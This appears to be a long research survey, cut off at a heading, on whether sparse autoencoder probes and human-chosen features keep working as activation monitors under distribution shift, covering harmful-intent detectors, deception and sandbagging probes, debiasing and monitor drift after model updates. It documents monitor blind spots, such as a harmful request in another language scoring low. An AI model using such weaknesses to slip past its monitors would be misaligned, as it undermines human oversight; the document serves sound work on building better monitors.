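Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each text, they recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, at the last token and passed them through a publicly available SAE. They then ranked each latent i by

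|mean(zᵢ | y = 1) − mean(zᵢ | y = 0)|

which is the difference in its average activity between the two classes of training examples. They kept the top k latents, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those alone. Larger values of k generally gave better scores, at the cost of a probe that is harder to read.

The team tested whether SAE probes would help a developer who already had five ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from the ordinary methods and then from a set that also included SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC, unsurprisingly, since an SAE discards some of the information in the activations. The team had expected SAE probes to help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled,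 but found no average improvement there either.

For eight of the tasks, the team also had test data with a distribution shift. Three sets changed the language of the text, two contained especially hard examples of grammar and logical entailment, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. On these tasks, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations, and logistic regression usually did better. Eight tasks are a small sample, and several involve the same kind of shift, so the result is weak evidence of how often SAE probes would do worse on other tasks.

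### The "living room" latent

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The SAE had a seemingly ideal latent, which a language model had described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours. This latent alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The team then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English phrase and did not respond to the French one.

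The description was correct for the texts on which the latent fired, but the latent was narrower than the description suggested. This mistake is hard to notice because a language model usually writes the description from texts on which the latent fires and a random selection of texts on which it doesn't, which will rarely include French text about a living room. A description is better evidence of what a latent responds to than of what it misses. In a safety monitor the misses can be dangerous, because a harmful request in a language the latent doesn't cover would get a low score.

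The table gives AUROCs for the eight latents that best separated the English training examples, with their descriptions shortened. The English figures come from validation data.

| Description of the latent | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Settings, especially indoor ones, and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house, such as kitchen or basement | 0.75 | 0.62 |
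| Places and attractions, especially in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms and computer components | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

A latent with a relevant description did not always transfer. In French, the latent for rooms and enclosed spaces did slightly worse than guessing, while the latent for laboratory equipment scored best. Kantamneni and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest that the description may be inaccurate or that the French test set may contain its own artifact.

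They considered two explanations for the failures under shift. The probes might rely on spurious latents, or the relevant latents might fail to generalize. They favour the second explanation because removing latents that looked irrelevant recovered only a small part of the lost performance on two tasks and made a third worse. Some of the latents' descriptions are also wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description mentioned only the names of researchers and scientific authors.

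### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and designed their test around the kind of shift a safety monitor would face. The training set combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. They wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, text meant to stop a model from refusing. They also created some harmless prompts with alarming content, such as ones that only asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request.

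The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850. The test set drew on different collections, used jailbreaks absent from the training data, and disguised harmless prompts in new ways, such as asking the model to repeat a text in capital letters. A probe that had learned the wording of particular jailbreaks should have failed on it.

The dense probe's AUROC barely fell, from 1.0 on the training and validation data to about 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted it well and was nearly perfect on new examples from the same distribution, but was distinctly worse on the shifted data. This readable probe had both a larger drop and a lower score than the dense probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

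One possible reason was that the SAE had been trained on ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations, and so lacked the right latents. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about equally well.

The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This probe could use everything the latents retained, so its losses can't come from selecting too few of them. Its score was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on x on test data from the training distribution, but 0.048 lower on the shifted data. With the SAE that had further training on chat, the gap on the shifted data was 0.039. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly on the shifted data.

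The test could hardly have shown an advantage for SAEs, because the dense probe already had an AUROC of 0.999. The dense probe had also benefited from the SAE, since the team had removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that it had found using readable latents. The results may therefore understate how useful latents are in preparing a training set. But they show that a dense probe can survive quite a large shift without readable features, at least when its training data are clean and varied. Smith and colleagues note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

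### Where latents did better

An earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues had produced a more favourable result for latents when the language of the prompts changed. They tested their bioweapons classifiers on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The classifier that used latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one that used raw activations. The difference was smaller on the untranslated prompts, and on prompts written by people, the classifier that used raw activations did slightly better. The team described all these results as preliminary.

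Several differences might explain why latents still worked after translation here but not in the living-room task. The classifier could combine many latents, so if one responded only to English, another might still respond to the Korean version. It also used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, not just its value at the last token. The team had also trained the SAE on extra biology texts, which may have given it better latents for the subject.

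Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that using the highest value gave latents an unfair advantage. A latent's highest value is informative because the latent is meant to be zero unless its concept is present, whereas a single coordinate of the raw activations usually has no such meaning. In their tests, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the highest values. Adding an attention probe to the ordinary methods reduced the latter figure to 8.7%. Subhash and Josh, the paper's lead authors, write in a post about it that they really wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. The team did not have the biology prompts, so they could not check whether a better baseline would have erased that advantage too.

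The best practical evidence for SAE probes comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire built a monitor for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, the monitor was trained only on synthetic data, but it had to work on real messages in English and Japanese. The probes classified each token separately, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the main one.

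SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real data. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. But a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched them when the monitor had to mark the exact boundaries of each item, and did better when it only had to mark at least half of the item.

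This result is better evidence for SAE latents than for readable monitors. The classifier was a random forest (many decision trees) with access to all 32,768 latents, and nobody selected them for their meaning. Goodfire says the latents it used are very interpretable but does not report that analysis. Decision trees may also favour latents, because each split in a tree uses a single coordinate, and a concept in the raw activations is usually spread over many. That can't be the whole explanation, since the SAE probe also beat attention probes, which don't have this limitation.

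Goodfire suggests reasons why its findings differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger, and the task concerns individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text is Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. On test data from the training distribution, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes in Japanese and in the mixed set, but not in English alone. Goodfire's SAE also had fewer latents than most, only eight for each activation dimension. A larger SAE may split a general concept into narrow ones, and a probe trained on little data may then pick up only some of them.

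### Images and unanswerable questions

Results for images depend heavily on the test. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the outputs of three image encoders for ImageNet photographs. They then trained a linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes on either the original outputs or the SAE latents. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and then with the SAE.

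| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Unusually hard photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

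In Olson and colleagues' results, SAE features lowered average accuracy across four shifted sets, slightly for DINOv2 and CLIP and by about three points for ResNet, although the paper concludes that they improve generalization. The average shift gap grew for all three encoders. With DINOv2, the features helped on three of the four sets but lowered accuracy on artistic images by almost nine points.

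The loss on artistic images is a problem for the original argument, because an abstract feature for "whale" should respond to a painted whale as well as it does to a photographed one. The SAEs were trained only on ImageNet's training images, which may have made their latents too narrow, as the living-room latent was limited to English. But the small gains on sketches don't fit this explanation. The classifiers again used all the latents, so the experiment tests the SAE's representation rather than a short list of meaningful features.

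In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a question can be answered from the information given, a more abstract target than rooms or phone numbers. They searched for single latents in Gemma 2 that predicted this on SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, and trained a dense probe on the same data. On new SQuAD examples, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the dense probe about 90%.

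Neither kind of probe was reliable on other datasets. Several latents and the dense probe did well on equations, where the unanswerable questions contained an unknown variable. Some latents matched the dense probe on another set of passages. A few did fairly well on questions about celebrities, where the dense probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. Dense probes trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in similar directions, but their scores on the other datasets varied a lot.

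When the team searched each dataset separately, they found latents with over 80% accuracy for every one. These were often different from the ones they had found with SQuAD, and the usual search had missed them. Combining several latents improved results on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent.

Those latents may not have represented answerability. In the celebrity data, the answerable questions named famous actors and the others named invented people, so a latent that responds to fame would do well. For equations, a latent would only need to detect an undefined letter. The model may represent what people call answerability as several unrelated concepts.

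### More concepts than dimensions

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, offer a mathematical account of why both linear probes and SAEs might fail after a shift. Suppose that a model represents its concepts by a vector z, with one entry for each concept, and that its activations are

y = Wz

Each column of W is the direction of one concept. If z has more entries than y, the concepts have to share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Infinitely many vectors z then produce the same y. But if only a few concepts are active at a time, we may still be able to work out which ones.

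A linear probe can fail to single out a concept even when the activations identify it. For example, a model might have two activation dimensions and three concepts, exactly one of which is active in each input. If concept A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (½, ½), the activation (½, ½) can only mean C. But any linear probe gives C the average of its scores for A and B, so it can never score C higher than both and can't single it out.

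Suppose the training data contain only A and C. A probe that subtracts the first coordinate from the second gives A a score of −1 and C a score of 0, which separates them perfectly. If B appears in later data, it scores 1, so the probe classifies it as C by a wider margin than C itself. A nonlinear method that finds which direction matches the activation would identify all three correctly.

The same problem arises with many concepts. Let n be the number of concepts and k the number active at once. Leaving out constant factors, nonlinear recovery needs about

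k · ln(n/k)

dimensions, while recovering the concepts with a linear map needs about

(k²/ln k) · ln(n/k)

For a million concepts with 100 active at once, these come to about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the first method but far too few for the second. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the constants are missing. They also apply to recovering concepts in general, so one important concept could still have a direction that other concepts hardly disturb. That would be consistent with the near-perfect dense probe for harmful intent.

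### Does the fault lie in the dictionary?

An SAE is nonlinear, so in principle it could recover concepts that a linear probe cannot. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true W. They withheld certain combinations of concepts during training. For example, concept 1 might appear with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concept 1 never appeared with concept 3. The label depended only on concept 1. Because concept 2 always accompanied concept 1 in training, a classifier could partly rely on concept 2, but that association did not hold in the test data.

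The team compared SAEs with a slower method that searches separately for the best sparse code h for each input, by minimizing

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

SAE training uses the same two penalties. When this search used the true W, a simple classifier applied to the resulting codes reached about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the task was solvable. When the search used the directions an SAE had learned, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of those directions were substantially wrong and a better search could not correct for that.

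The slower method could also learn its own dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy on the withheld combinations, against 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, the dictionary it learned was poor and it was less accurate than the probe. More training data improved this method considerably but did not close the gap for SAEs.

There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text datasets with Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the slower method, 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an SAE. These tests involved no distribution shift, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts.

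SAE latents can also change between training runs, which is another reason to doubt that current dictionaries list a model's concepts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in another run. The cause was a single direction that accounted for almost all the variation in the activations, which each SAE reconstructed from a different set of latents. Removing this direction before training raised the share of important latents that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%.

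This fault probably doesn't explain the results on harmful intent or the 113 datasets, because those experiments used Gemma 2 9B, where about 90% of the most important latents recurred even before the correction. Across the models in the study, though, only 44 to 68% of all latents recurred after the correction. A monitor built on the rest would depend partly on the random start of the SAE's training.

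*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault called feature absorption. Suppose one latent represents words beginning with S. Training rewards an SAE for using few latents at once, so it may learn a separate latent for short words beginning with S and stop activating the general one on them. The general latent then has gaps that aren't in its description.

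To discourage this, the team replaced 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with an ellipsis, which breaks up words that often occur together. On the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, the average score rose by 1.48% for a small Pythia model and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B. Better training can therefore make latents somewhat more robust, but probes on raw activations still scored higher on both models.

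### Three readings of the failures

If SAE probes transfer poorly because current SAEs are poor, better SAEs should eventually fix the problem. The loss in reconstruction, the benefit of training on chat data and the simulations with a known W all support this explanation. But Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found only a slight upward trend in probe performance that was not statistically significant.

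Smith and colleagues also consider that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no short list of latents for it. This is consistent with their finding that no single latent fit their training set, and with Heindrich and colleagues' finding of different latents for each kind of unanswerable question. Phone numbers and email addresses are more sharply defined, which may be one reason SAE probes did well at Rakuten. But a living room is also a simple concept, and its latent failed in French. And if harmful intent were too vague to be a concept at all, a dense probe probably would not have recognized it so well in new data.

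Readability may also never have been a good reason to expect transfer, since an accurate SAE should have latents for nameable artifacts as well as for the target. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle this, because one of the true concepts determined the label exactly, so a classifier with the correct code could predict the label better from that concept than from the one that accompanied it. An artifact that predicted the training labels as well as the target did would remain a problem even with a perfect dictionary.

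These readings are compatible, and the first probably explains a good part of the measured losses. But a better dictionary would mainly stop SAE probes from losing information that dense probes already have. To outperform a dense probe after a shift, an SAE probe would also need to use the right latents, and in nearly all these comparisons the latents were selected using the training data alone. Marks therefore did not consider such results a fair test of meaningful features. They are strong evidence against the expectation that a sparse, readable probe will find the stable features by itself, but much weaker evidence against a probe whose latents a person has chosen.

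## Choosing which features a monitor may use

A monitor with readable inputs fairly tests the claim only if someone selected those inputs for their meaning or for their role in the monitored model's computation. Marks suggests that a person could whitelist certain SAE latents, so the probe may use only those, or blacklist some, so it may use only the rest.

Choosing which features a monitor may use matters most when an artifact fits the training labels perfectly. A learner then can't use the labels to distinguish the artifact from the target, but a person who knows what each feature stands for may be able to.

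### Removing latents by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, created this situation deliberately. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender predicted the label equally well. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

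Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's performance on the training data. The effect of latent a on input x is m(x | a = 0) − m(x), where m is the classifier's loss on the correct label. The team approximated this effect with gradients, because rerunning the model for every latent would take too long. It was large for 67 latents.
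2. Have a person inspect each of these latents, using the texts on which it fires most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of them promoted language associated with women in biographies of women.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

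The table gives accuracy on the test set, in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the accuracy on profession for the group, out of four, on which the classifier did worst.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Probe limited to a list of concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
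| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed with the help of gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without any labelled male nurses or female professors. For the fifth row, the team used labels from the balanced data to find the 55 latents that contributed most to recognizing gender. People who judged the latents by reading them did as well on average and better for the worst group.

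Retraining is a demanding check because gender still predicts the label in the biased data. If setting the latents to zero had left much information about gender in the activations, the classifier could have learned to use it again. The team also tried the method on neurons instead of latents, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

### Deleting the pronouns instead

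The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler remedy, which is to remove pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train an ordinary probe on what remains. This probe was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. But it read the model's activations at layer 1. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5%.

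The post also found that much of SHIFT's effect came from latents in the token embeddings, before the model takes the surrounding words into account. Removing only the 10 irrelevant latents there gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. SHIFT may therefore have worked on this task largely by deleting gendered words indirectly.

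This weakens the case for SAEs, but not the case for choosing features by their meaning. Someone who deletes "she" and "Mrs" is also removing features because they have no bearing on whether a person is a nurse. Both methods depend on the same human judgement, and both clearly beat the uncorrected classifier.

In a reply to the post, Marks agreed that word deletion matches SHIFT here, and worried that SHIFT might fail wherever word deletion fails. He saw one advantage in using latents, which can reveal a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know about the correlation before deleting the words. Elsewhere, Marks puts more weight on removing a known artifact when no available data separate it from the target. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer its user believes, and labels from people who share the user's mistakes would reward the user's answer.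 Another participant in that discussion doubted that this problem would arise often if developers seriously tried to create the missing data.

According to the post on word deletion, later researchers have tested similar methods on harder datasets with promising results, but those settings are still fairly artificial. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes one such test, Spurious Correlation Removal. An SAE scores well if it concentrates an unwanted attribute in a few latents, so that removing them corrects a probe without retraining.

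### When the relevant latents fail too

Removing an artifact helps only if the remaining features still work on the new data. They did in the biographies, because the test set changed how gender related to profession but not how people described their jobs. Kantamneni and colleagues tried selecting features by meaning on three tasks where the new data differed in other ways.

For each task, the researchers started with the eight latents that best separated the training examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent, and another language model, o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The prompt described how the test data would differ and instructed o1 to rank spurious latents lower. The researchers then compared a probe on all eight latents with probes on only the highest-ranked ones.

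Reducing the set from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for recognizing the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for judging logical entailment. For the third task, telling whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper's main text gives a rise of 0.077, which conflicts with its conclusion that the task needs all eight latents. The plot caption and the appendix both describe the pruning as a failure on this task, so the score probably fell by 0.077.

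Even the successful cases recovered little. The one latent kept for "living room" was clearly the right one, but removing the other seven couldn't make it respond to the French phrase.

The test also gave o1 little to choose from. All eight candidates came from a search on English sentences, so if the SAE had a latent for the French phrase, the search would probably have missed it. A person who knew that the monitor would be used on French text could have searched the SAE's whole dictionary for one. That would have been closer to whitelisting, but the experiment didn't test it.

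Selecting latents by their descriptions also requires the descriptions to be accurate on new text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this with SAEs for models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. A language model judged which documents had the property in a latent's description, and the paper compared these judgements with the documents on which the latent fired. On chat data, which resembled the SAE training data, the larger model's latents matched their descriptions better than the smaller model's did. On other kinds of text, the two did about equally well. A larger model may therefore not make the descriptions more reliable where the data have shifted most.

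### Choosing components for a deception probe

The post on word deletion suggests improving the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as a convincing test of SHIFT. Yoo and Skapars did something similar with four of the same datasets, using principal components instead of SAE latents. They first needed labelled examples from the test domains to find the components that transfer from roleplaying data. They then asked whether a language model could find those components by their meaning.

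For each of 100 components, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It was instructed to give low ratings to surface cues and habits of wording. No component got more than 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that got a 6 in two separate runs and trained the probe on the roleplaying data using only those components.

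| Test | All activations | 19 components chosen by meaning | Components chosen with labels from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a trade based on inside information | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The figures are AUROCs. In a third test, the model had to confirm that it had not used inside information. The original probe already did well on this test, and the choice of components made little difference.

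The descriptions of the approved components were fairly abstract. One contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and another concerned hedging and defensive public-relations language. GPT-5-mini gave only a 3 to a component that contrasted words about illness and leave with words about project status. Yet the search with labelled examples had selected this component for both insider-trading reports and sandbagging. Either the description missed what the component represents, or a feature with no obvious connection to deception can still help detect it.

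Yoo and Skapars included two controls. A probe on the 19 components with the highest variance did much worse on the two harder tests, and a probe on the 81 rejected components did worse on all three. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of meaning. The 15 components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred badly as a group, and 11 of them are among the 19 with the highest variance. A random set of 19 would omit most of those 15 too, so it might also beat the high-variance control. Comparing GPT-5-mini's choice with many random sets would show how much that choice contributed, much as Pang and colleagues compared a pathologist's ranking with a random one.

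Knowing which components matter in the new domain isn't always enough either. Yoo and Skapars ranked the components by their importance in a probe trained on sandbagging, then used the top ones to train a second probe on roleplaying data. The second probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component may be strongly related to deception in both datasets but in opposite directions, so training on the roleplaying data gives it the wrong sign for sandbagging. The study used one 8-billion-parameter model and one training dataset, and did not test whether the model uses the components as their descriptions suggest.

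### Cleaning the data instead of the probe

Readable features can also reveal misleading cues in a dataset before anyone trains the final monitor. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the latent that best separated human text from ChatGPT text and found one with an AUROC of 0.82. Its automatic description mentioned statistical data and measurements, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. When they checked the dataset, they found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Their probes read the activations at the last token, which made this difference especially easy to use.

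An ordinary probe led to the same discovery when the team ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it gave its highest scores to punctuation. The latent's practical advantage was that public databases already list the texts on which it fires. An SAE probe also divides the evidence among several latents, which a person can inspect one at a time, whereas an ordinary probe gives a single score that may mix several cues.

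Smith and colleagues found formatting differences in their data on harmful requests in the same way. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The collections also differed in how often prompts ended with a closing bracket. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, though they thought other methods could probably have found the patterns given more time.

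An audit can also expose wrong labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on bad grammar. Many of the sentences on which it differed from the labels were in fact ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with those disputed labels, the latent matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. The two were about equally accurate on the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse than the probe on the correctly labelled sentences. An ordinary probe again picked out many of the mislabelled sentences.

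These audits use meaning to choose the training data, then leave the monitor free to use any feature. That worked well for Smith and colleagues, who removed the formatting differences and got a dense probe that was nearly perfect on shifted data. But removing every trace of a hospital from an X-ray is harder than stripping a bracket from a prompt. SHIFT is more useful when the artifact is hard to remove from the data, provided that someone can find the latents that carry it.

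### Locating a variable inside the model

A monitor can also use features chosen for their role in the model's computation. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such features to predict whether a language model's answer was right.

One of their tasks is to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to". The right answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. Earlier research suggests that models work out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then copy the name from that position. Huang and colleagues treat the position as a variable V with two possible values, and look for the part of the activations that represents it.

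To find it, they use interchange interventions, which move part of the activations from one prompt to another. Suppose the second prompt is "Carl and Dora went to the shop, and Carl gave a book to". Here the unrepeated name comes second. If the researchers move only the value of V from this prompt to the first one, the model should answer "Ben", the second name in the first prompt. The intervention is

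r_new = (I − QᵀQ)·r_base + QᵀQ·r_source

Here r_base and r_source are the activations for the first and second prompts, and QᵀQ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace. Training adjusts Q until the swaps change the model's answers as predicted. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how well the subspace represents V.

The next step, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still uses this variable on a new prompt. It takes the part of the new prompt's activations that should hold V and inserts it into k familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the second name, it should now answer the familiar prompts with the second name too. The more often this happens, the more likely the original answer is to be right. If it doesn't happen, the model probably reached its answer in some other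 way. The check could miss an error in which the model computes the wrong position and then uses it consistently, at least when the expected result comes from the model's own answer.

### Probes that differ only in where they look

Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides the names task, they used one about whether a price falls within a range (PriceTag), two that test knowledge (RAVEL and MMLU), and one that tests whether the model follows an instruction (UnlearnHP). Each task had two kinds of shift, such as typing errors, a new language or reworded prompts. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC on eight of the ten shifts.

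It is a different kind of method from a probe, so this result doesn't isolate the value of causal features. For a closer comparison, the team trained three sets of linear probes on the same labels. One set used the activations at the last token of the prompt, a common choice. Another used only the causal variables, and the third used only the "background", the part of the activations outside the causal subspace. The table gives their AUROCs before and after the shift.

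| Task and change | Last token | Background | Causal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.595 → 0.556 | 0.955 → 0.693 |
| PriceTag, typing errors | 0.955 → 0.840 | 0.595 → 0.597 | 0.955 → 0.862 |
| Names, names from another language | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.737 → 0.541 | 0.914 → 0.806 |
| Names, reworded prompts | 0.822 → 0.444 | 0.737 → 0.749 | 0.914 → 0.665 |
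| RAVEL, another language | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.859 → 0.812 | 0.895 → 0.910 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.859 → 0.837 | 0.895 → 0.917 |

On PriceTag and RAVEL, the last-token and causal probes were equally good before the shift, and the causal probe was better after all four changes, by a modest average of about 0.06. These comparisons are very close to an ideal test of the claim because the probes differ only in their features. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the two probes scored almost the same throughout, apparently because the causal variables were at the last token.

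The causal probe beat the background probe on seven of the ten shifts, but the reworded names task was an exception. The last-token probe fell below chance and the causal probe lost 0.249, while the background probe didn't fall and scored higher than both after the shift. This result shows that a feature can be stable without belonging to the known mechanism.

A causal role doesn't guarantee that a feature is useful either. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

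### What the method needs to know in advance

To use counterfactual simulation, someone must first work out how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues took their causal models from earlier research, which was fairly complete for PriceTag and the names task but only partial for the others. For MMLU, whose questions range from law to algebra, they relied on the questions' shared multiple-choice format. A partial account can still help. When distracting text was added to the MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810, compared with 0.770 for the model's confidence in its own answer.

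The method also works better if researchers can write rules for reading the answer. On PriceTag with a different currency, it scored 0.856 with such rules and 0.624 without them, which was no better than the last-token probe. It requires extra runs of the model for every new prompt, and the technique for locating variables assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. Confidence scores need none of this preparation and sometimes did well, reaching 0.931 on lengthened UnlearnHP prompts. However, they fell from 0.935 to 0.650 on the reworded names task.

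All ten shifts left the task unchanged, which favours a method that checks for one known solution. Correctness was also an unusually suitable target, because it depends directly on what the model computed to produce its answer. The causal features in Nastl and Hardt's tables were often only a few weak influences on the outcome, which may help explain why they did so much worse. A deception monitor would need an account of how a model decides to deceive, comparable to the account of how it chooses between two names. That account would be much harder to write if deception involves several different concepts, as the failures of probes on new kinds of lie suggest.

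## When the monitored model changes

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a monitor that reads activations also faces shift from changes to the model it monitors. AI companies fine-tune, compress and replace their language models, and each update can change the activations even if users send the same prompts. The updated model may still represent harmful intent as clearly as before, but along a different direction in activation space.

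Suppose an update rotates every activation, so that x becomes x′ = Rx. A probe with weights Rw would give the updated model exactly the old scores, because

(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x

The model therefore still represents the concept. But the old probe still uses w, and w·(Rx) generally differs from w·x. A sparse autoencoder has the same problem, because its encoder weights are also fixed. After a rotation, a latent may fire on different texts, which would make its description wrong.

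Small numerical differences in how a model runs are not enough to cause this. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested probes on three models with unchanged weights, varying only the numerical precision and the number of prompts processed together. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. More changed during generation, mainly because rounding sometimes led the model to write different words.

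### Losing the ranking and losing the threshold

An update to the model can make the monitor rank examples less accurately, which lowers its AUROC. It can also shift all the scores without changing their order, so that the old threshold triggers too many alarms or too few.

Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts.

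| After the update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| The gap between the means halves | 1% | 20% | 0.86 |

A developer can correct the second and third cases by moving the threshold. No threshold can correct the fourth, which requires a better direction.

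### How often updates damage the ranking

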